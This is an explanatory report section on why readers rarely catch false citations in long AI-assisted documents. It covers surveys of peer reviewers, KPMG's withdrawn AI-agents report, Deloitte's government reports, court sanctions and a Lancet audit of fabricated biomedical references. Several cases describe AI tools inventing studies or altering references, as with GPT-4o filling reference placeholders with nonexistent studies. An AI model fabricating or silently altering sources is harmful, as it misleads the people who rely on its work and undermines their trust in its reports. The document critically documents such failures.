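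Peer review is probably the closest human parallel to checking a long report. A reviewer receives a finished document with dozens of references and has a professional duty to find its faults. In the survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 reviewers (77%) said they didn't check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one. The sample is small, so the true share who don't check thoroughly could be from about 59% to 88%. Reviewers have more reason to trust references than deep research users do, because a fake one would embarrass the author.

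Authors in the same survey admitted to similar shortcuts, even though their careers depend on accurate references. Of the 94 who answered, 39 said they copied reference entries without checking them, and 13 of 75 said they had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them.

Checking also takes longer for a long report. Participants in the study by Venkit and colleagues clicked on about one source per answer, or about a third of those cited. If they opened one source in a deep research report with 41 citations, they would have about a 23% chance of encountering an unsupported citation, by the earlier spot-check calculation. If they opened a third, or about 14, the chance would be 97%. The short-answer studies don't show which is more realistic, but opening one seems more likely for a busy reader, since reading 14 pages could take most of an hour.

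Length could even make readers more trusting. Search Arena voters' preference for longer answers was about half as strong on factual questions as it was overall, which implies that it was stronger on open-ended questions, the kind people give to deep research tools. The answers they judged averaged only about 170 to 420 words, depending on the type of question, and the preference may well stop or reverse before 15,000 words.

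The user's knowledge may matter more than the length. All 21 participants in the study by Venkit and colleagues complained of citations that didn't match the text. They were well placed to notice because many of the questions came from their own fields. OpenAI's guide recommends deep research for "trying to get oriented in an unfamiliar space". People new to a subject have little confidence in their ability to judge the result, and Lee and colleagues found that people with little such confidence were less likely to think critically about it.

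### Would a plan or activity history help?

Comparing a report with its research plan could help a user spot an omission. An activity history might expose a doubtful choice, as it did for the journalist who found the mismatched age bands. But many users may not look at either, since the studies above suggest that many people ignore optional information. None of those studies gave participants a plan or a history, so they can't show how many more errors people would find with one.

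Unlike the other two engines, Bing Copilot showed the source when a participant hovered over a sentence, and one participant thought this would lead more people to check. Yet Copilot's users hovered over as many sources as Perplexity's and clicked on the fewest. This is weak evidence because only seven people used each engine, but it shows that users can like a feature without checking more because of it.

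Ding and colleagues argue that people trust an answer more when they could check it, whether or not they do. So a long list of searches in an activity history could also make users more confident without making them more careful.

Features that users can't skip may work better. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to wait for it or interact with it than when they only received an explanation. For instance, a research tool could ask the user to confirm the three most important claims before it allows an export. Users can skip reviewing ChatGPT's research plan, because the run starts automatically after 60 seconds.

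Researchers could measure the effect of the activity history by planting known errors in long reports, giving only some readers the history, and recording how many errors each group finds and how long they take. Time matters because the history gives users more to read.

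## Published documents with false citations

People often pass a finished report on to a colleague, client, editor or judge, who could catch a false citation that the first user missed. In the cases below, false citations still ended up in published reports and court filings.

None of these cases is known to involve the deep research mode of Gemini or ChatGPT. In some, the people responsible admitted using another AI tool, and in others outsiders only suspect that one was used. The cases are therefore fairly direct evidence about how people review finished documents, but weaker evidence about deep research tools.

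### KPMG's report on AI agents

In October 2025, KPMG International, which coordinates the KPMG accounting and consulting firms, published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*. One section presented case studies of organisations around the world that, according to KPMG, were using AI agents to serve customers. It had 45 references, each attached to a case study. KPMG also released local versions, such as a Belgian one, that were nearly identical apart from the foreword and contact details.

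GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, examined the report's 45 references in June 2026. According to its *Chasing the Hallucinations*, only five accurately identified a real source. KPMG got the title, author or date wrong in another 28, but GPTZero could still match them to real sources. It couldn't identify a source for the remaining 12. So the 40 references with problems did not necessarily all cite invented sources.

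The 28 altered references differ in how well their sources support KPMG's account. The one for the voice assistant in Škoda cars had the wrong title and date, but Škoda did publish a press release on the subject that supports KPMG's account. The one for the Dutch telecoms company KPN led to a Microsoft page on which "agents" means human employees. For its claim that the Japanese railway JR East used AI agents to predict disruptions, KPMG apparently relied on a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI.

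GPTZero also judged whether the 33 sources it could identify supported KPMG's claims. This table combines its two sets of verdicts.

| Reference | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Altered (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

Only one of the five accurate references fully supported its claim, while 11 of the 28 altered ones did. The numbers are too small to show that accurate references were worse, but correcting the titles would not have fixed KPMG's report.

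The reference for the Swiss bank UBS was one of the five accurate ones. A reader could have found the article in FinTech Magazine by searching for its title, but would have had to read it to see that it doesn't describe AI agents.

GPTZero's labels warrant some caution because the company profits when people worry about false citations. It also admits that its software flags any citation it can't verify online, which produces false alarms. Some verdicts in its review are debatable. For example, it gave a reference about Mercedes-Benz only partial credit because the source was poor, which is a different fault from failing to support the claim.

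But the main finding doesn't depend on GPTZero alone. The Financial Times verified the errors, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, and UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what KPMG wrote about them. These organisations know which AI systems they use, so their denials are probably the best evidence in the case.

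It is less clear how the errors got in. GPTZero suspects that someone asked an AI research tool for examples of companies using AI agents and that the tool exaggerated what it found. Its evidence is the consistent pattern of errors and its own detector, which rated several of the case studies as likely AI-written. GPTZero's explanation would fit the benchmark tests, in which research tools often cited real pages that didn't support their claims. But an ordinary chatbot could also alter titles when asked to tidy a reference list.

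GPTZero also suspects that no human at KPMG checked the citations, claims or sources. A link checker would not have been enough because the references, like those in many consulting reports, had no web addresses.

KPMG withdrew the report after the investigation, according to Tech Edition's *KPMG withdraws AI report after investigation uncovers widespread inaccuracies*. By then it had been online for about eight months. Trade publications and a major Czech newspaper had covered it, and GPTZero showed ChatGPT and Gemini citing it. A research tool that finds such a report could easily treat it as a strong source. In the false-document test by Zhu and colleagues, agents were more likely to accept a false conclusion when the document seemed to come from an authoritative publisher.

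### Reports for governments

In May 2025, a commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the Make America Healthy Again report, which cited articles that don't exist. The report cited one as evidence that doctors overprescribe drugs in an estimated 25–40% of mild asthma cases. According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the news outlet NOTUS contacted the listed first author, the lung specialist Harold Farber, who called the claim an "overgeneralization" of his research.

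The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed "formatting issues", which doesn't explain the asthma claim very well. If only the reference had been wrong, the commission could have kept the figures and cited the right article. Instead, the updated report dropped the figures and stated only that there was evidence that one type of drug, oral corticosteroids, was overprescribed for mild asthma.

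PolitiFact presents the use of AI only as a possibility. An invented article under a real researcher's name is a typical language model error, but it doesn't show which tool the commission used, if any.

The Australian government paid Deloitte's Australian firm about $290,000 to review the computer system that applies the rules for welfare recipients. Deloitte's 237-page report, published on 4 July 2025, cited academic papers that don't exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte disclosed using a language model, but for a different part of the work.

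Deloitte had released the report to its client, and the government had published it, when Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, raised the errors. He was the first to do so, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. He was well placed to notice them because some of the false references named Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. Others named professors at Lund University in Sweden, according to another press report in the database.

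In October, Deloitte issued a corrected version. On page 58 it disclosed that it had used a set of tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *Deloitte will refund Australian government for AI hallucination-filled report*. It had used them to assess whether the system's code matched its requirements. Deloitte did not connect the tools to the references, so the disclosure doesn't establish where the false ones came from. In August, Crawford had asked the firm to explain that.

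Deloitte also stated that the corrections did not affect its findings. Rudge was not satisfied. The new version replaced single false references with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had not been based on any particular source. His suspicion is reasonable, though a claim can be true even if its reference is false. Readers can check the replacement references, but can't tell from them what Deloitte's staff had read when they wrote the claims.

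Fortune (2025) reported that the firm agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee, and a spokesperson said the firm had resolved the matter with the client. Senator Barbara Pocock called for a full refund.

Deloitte's Canadian firm came closest to admitting that it had used AI for research. Its 526-page healthcare report for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which cost nearly 1.6 million Canadian dollars, cited research that doesn't exist. Deloitte Canada said that "AI was not used to write the report" but that it had used AI for a limited number of research citations (Shibu, 2025, *This Government Paid Deloitte $1 Million for a Report*). It stood behind the report and promised to correct the citations. The premier's office and the health department didn't immediately reply to questions from Fortune in November 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

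Deloitte Canada's statement doesn't name the tool, but it suggests that people wrote the claims and AI supplied the sources afterwards. If so, a reviewer would have had to ask whether the author had read the sources, because the finished document wouldn't show it.

In April 2026, South Africa's government withdrew its draft national AI policy 17 days after publishing it, because the document cited fake research. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, wrote that the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without properly verifying them, according to Scroll.in. He promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance.

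### Court filings and the tools behind them

Court records identify the tools behind false citations more often than consulting firms do, because lawyers who file them often have to explain themselves to a judge. In a lawsuit against the insurer State Farm, lawyers from two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, submitted a brief with numerous false citations. They had used Google Gemini and two legal research products, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision, according to LawSites (2025). Vice attributes the false citations to an outline that one lawyer made with Gemini and sent to K&L Gates. Neither account mentions Gemini's deep research mode.

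Michael Wilner, whom the court had appointed to handle part of the case, discovered the problem when he looked up the cited decisions and couldn't find them. He concluded that apparently nobody at either firm had checked the research, and ordered the firms to pay $31,000. Each firm may have assumed that the other had checked it.

In another case, lawyers for Mike Lindell, the founder of MyPillow, filed a brief with "nearly thirty defective citations", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Court Sanctions Attorneys for Submitting Brief with AI-Generated False Citations* (2025). The researcher Damien Charlotin, who keeps a database of such cases, lists seven AI tools for this one, including Gemini, ChatGPT and Perplexity. All three have a deep research mode, but the list doesn't show whether the lawyers used that mode or which tool produced which error.

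Lawyers can also misidentify the tool that caused their errors. A Texas lawyer at first blamed a Westlaw research tool. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Attorney Sanctioned Over AI-Generated Citations in Filing* reported that he later realized ChatGPT's legal tool had changed some of his citations and added others when he pasted in his draft to improve the writing. He would have found the cause sooner if he had kept a copy of each draft.

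In several of these cases, no one reviewed the document. In a Kansas patent case, a judge found that five lawyers had broken the rule requiring them to make reasonable inquiries before signing a filing. All five signed it, but none had checked it. According to FindLaw, the lawyer who wrote it admitted that he hadn't checked the AI's results and mentioned family problems and the fear of missing a deadline. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026) names ChatGPT as the source of the false citations.

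In fewer cases, somebody looked and still missed the error. Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor and expert witness for the state of Minnesota, gave GPT-4o his bullet points and asked it to draft paragraphs. He had marked where he meant to add references later. GPT-4o filled in references there, and he didn't notice when he reviewed the draft, according to the law firm Dechert (2024). His declaration had three citation errors, including two citations of studies that don't exist, and the court excluded the whole declaration.

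A similar error appeared in a copyright case involving Anthropic, whose expert's declaration included a reference that linked to a real article but gave false details. Anthropic told the court that a manual citation check had missed the mistake. The judge questioned how that could have happened and struck out the paragraph containing the reference, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). Because the link worked, a checker would have had to compare the article's title and authors with the reference to see the error.

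### Why the cases can't give a rate

A single case proves that a false citation can get past a professor, a legal team, or a consulting firm and its client, but even many cases can't show how often this happens, because nobody reports on documents whose citations are correct. Suppose journalists exposed 20 faulty consulting reports in a year. If the firms had used AI on 200 reports that year, at least 10% of those would be faulty, but with 20,000 reports the known minimum would be only 0.1%.

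The way people find errors also affects which errors become known. GPTZero finds documents by automatically searching for false citations, so its cases contain them. In its study of papers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, a staff member checked every flagged citation by hand, according to Fortune (2026). That reduces false accusations but doesn't catch documents the scan missed, such as a report that links to a real study and misstates its result.

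Court filings probably produce so many cases partly because other people have a reason to check them. Opposing lawyers, which a consulting report doesn't face, want to find mistakes. The judge may also look up the decisions, and legal databases make it fairly easy to confirm that one doesn't exist. By June 2026, Charlotin had collected 1,600 cases from 35 countries, 1,116 of them from the United States. Zeta notes that people send him examples, so the list can't be definitive, and the American total may partly reflect where his contributors are.

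Most of the cases involve mainstream chatbots, particularly ChatGPT. A partial search of the Charlotin database found no decision that mentions Gemini's or OpenAI's deep research mode. Even a complete search would not rule out its use, since a lawyer who used deep research might tell the judge only that he had used ChatGPT.

### An audit of 2.5 million papers

Biomedical research is one of the few fields where a count of false citations also covers documents without any. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University became interested in the problem after an AI app he was using to polish his own paper inserted a fake citation. The citation got through several layers of peer review before an editor caught it, he recalled in WCBI's *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*.

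Topaz and four colleagues published their audit as a letter in The Lancet in May 2026. Their software went through about 2.5 million papers that appeared in an open collection of biomedical articles between January 2023 and February 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), it worked in three steps:

1. It looked up the identifier attached to each reference and compared the official record with the title and other details that the paper gave.
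2. It filtered the mismatches to remove false alarms. This included using AI to recognise harmless differences such as shortened titles, as Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) explains.
3. It searched four databases for the references that remained. It counted a reference as fabricated if none of them contained the work, and as an ordinary error if the work existed under another identifier.

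The software checked 97.1 million references and classified 4,046 as fabricated, in 2,810 papers. That is about one in 24,000 references and one in 890 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

The share of papers with fabricated references rose about sixfold by 2025 and about tenfold by early 2026. Press reports describe a twelvefold increase, which seems to refer to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers. That number rose from four in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025.

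The audit flagged some real references and missed some fabricated ones. When the researchers tested the software, 91% of the references it flagged were fabricated. If that holds for the whole set, about 3,700 of the 4,046 flagged references are fabricated. But the researchers didn't measure how many fabricated references the software missed, and, as Practical Neurology points out, they left out references without PubMed identifiers. A reference to a study that doesn't exist seems less likely to have an identifier, so the audit may have excluded many fabricated references, and the true rate could be a good deal higher.

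The cause of the increase is also uncertain. The timing fits the spread of chatbots from late 2022, allowing for the months it takes to publish a paper. The researchers also suspect paper mills, which sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, and mention changes in which journals the collection includes. In a 2025 paper about urinary surgery, published in a cancer journal, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. The researchers don't know whether its authors used AI.

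Even the 2026 rate is far below the 3% to 13% of links that were fabricated in tests of AI systems. Most authors probably don't copy references from AI tools, or they or their editors remove the bad ones, but the audit doesn't show how much each explanation contributes. It also checks only whether a cited work exists, so a citation to a real study that doesn't support the claim would pass. Many of KPMG's altered references would probably have passed too, because their sources exist.

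Review articles had a higher fabrication rate than other papers, at 16.7 per 10,000 papers against 10.6, according to CIDRAP. These figures seem to count papers with at least one fabricated reference, since about 11 per 10,000 papers in the whole audit had one. Review articles are also the papers most like deep research reports, since both gather and summarise other people's work.

Topaz and colleagues want publishers to check references automatically before peer review and to screen papers already published. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remain in the literature uncorrected, so doctors, researchers and research tools can still cite them.
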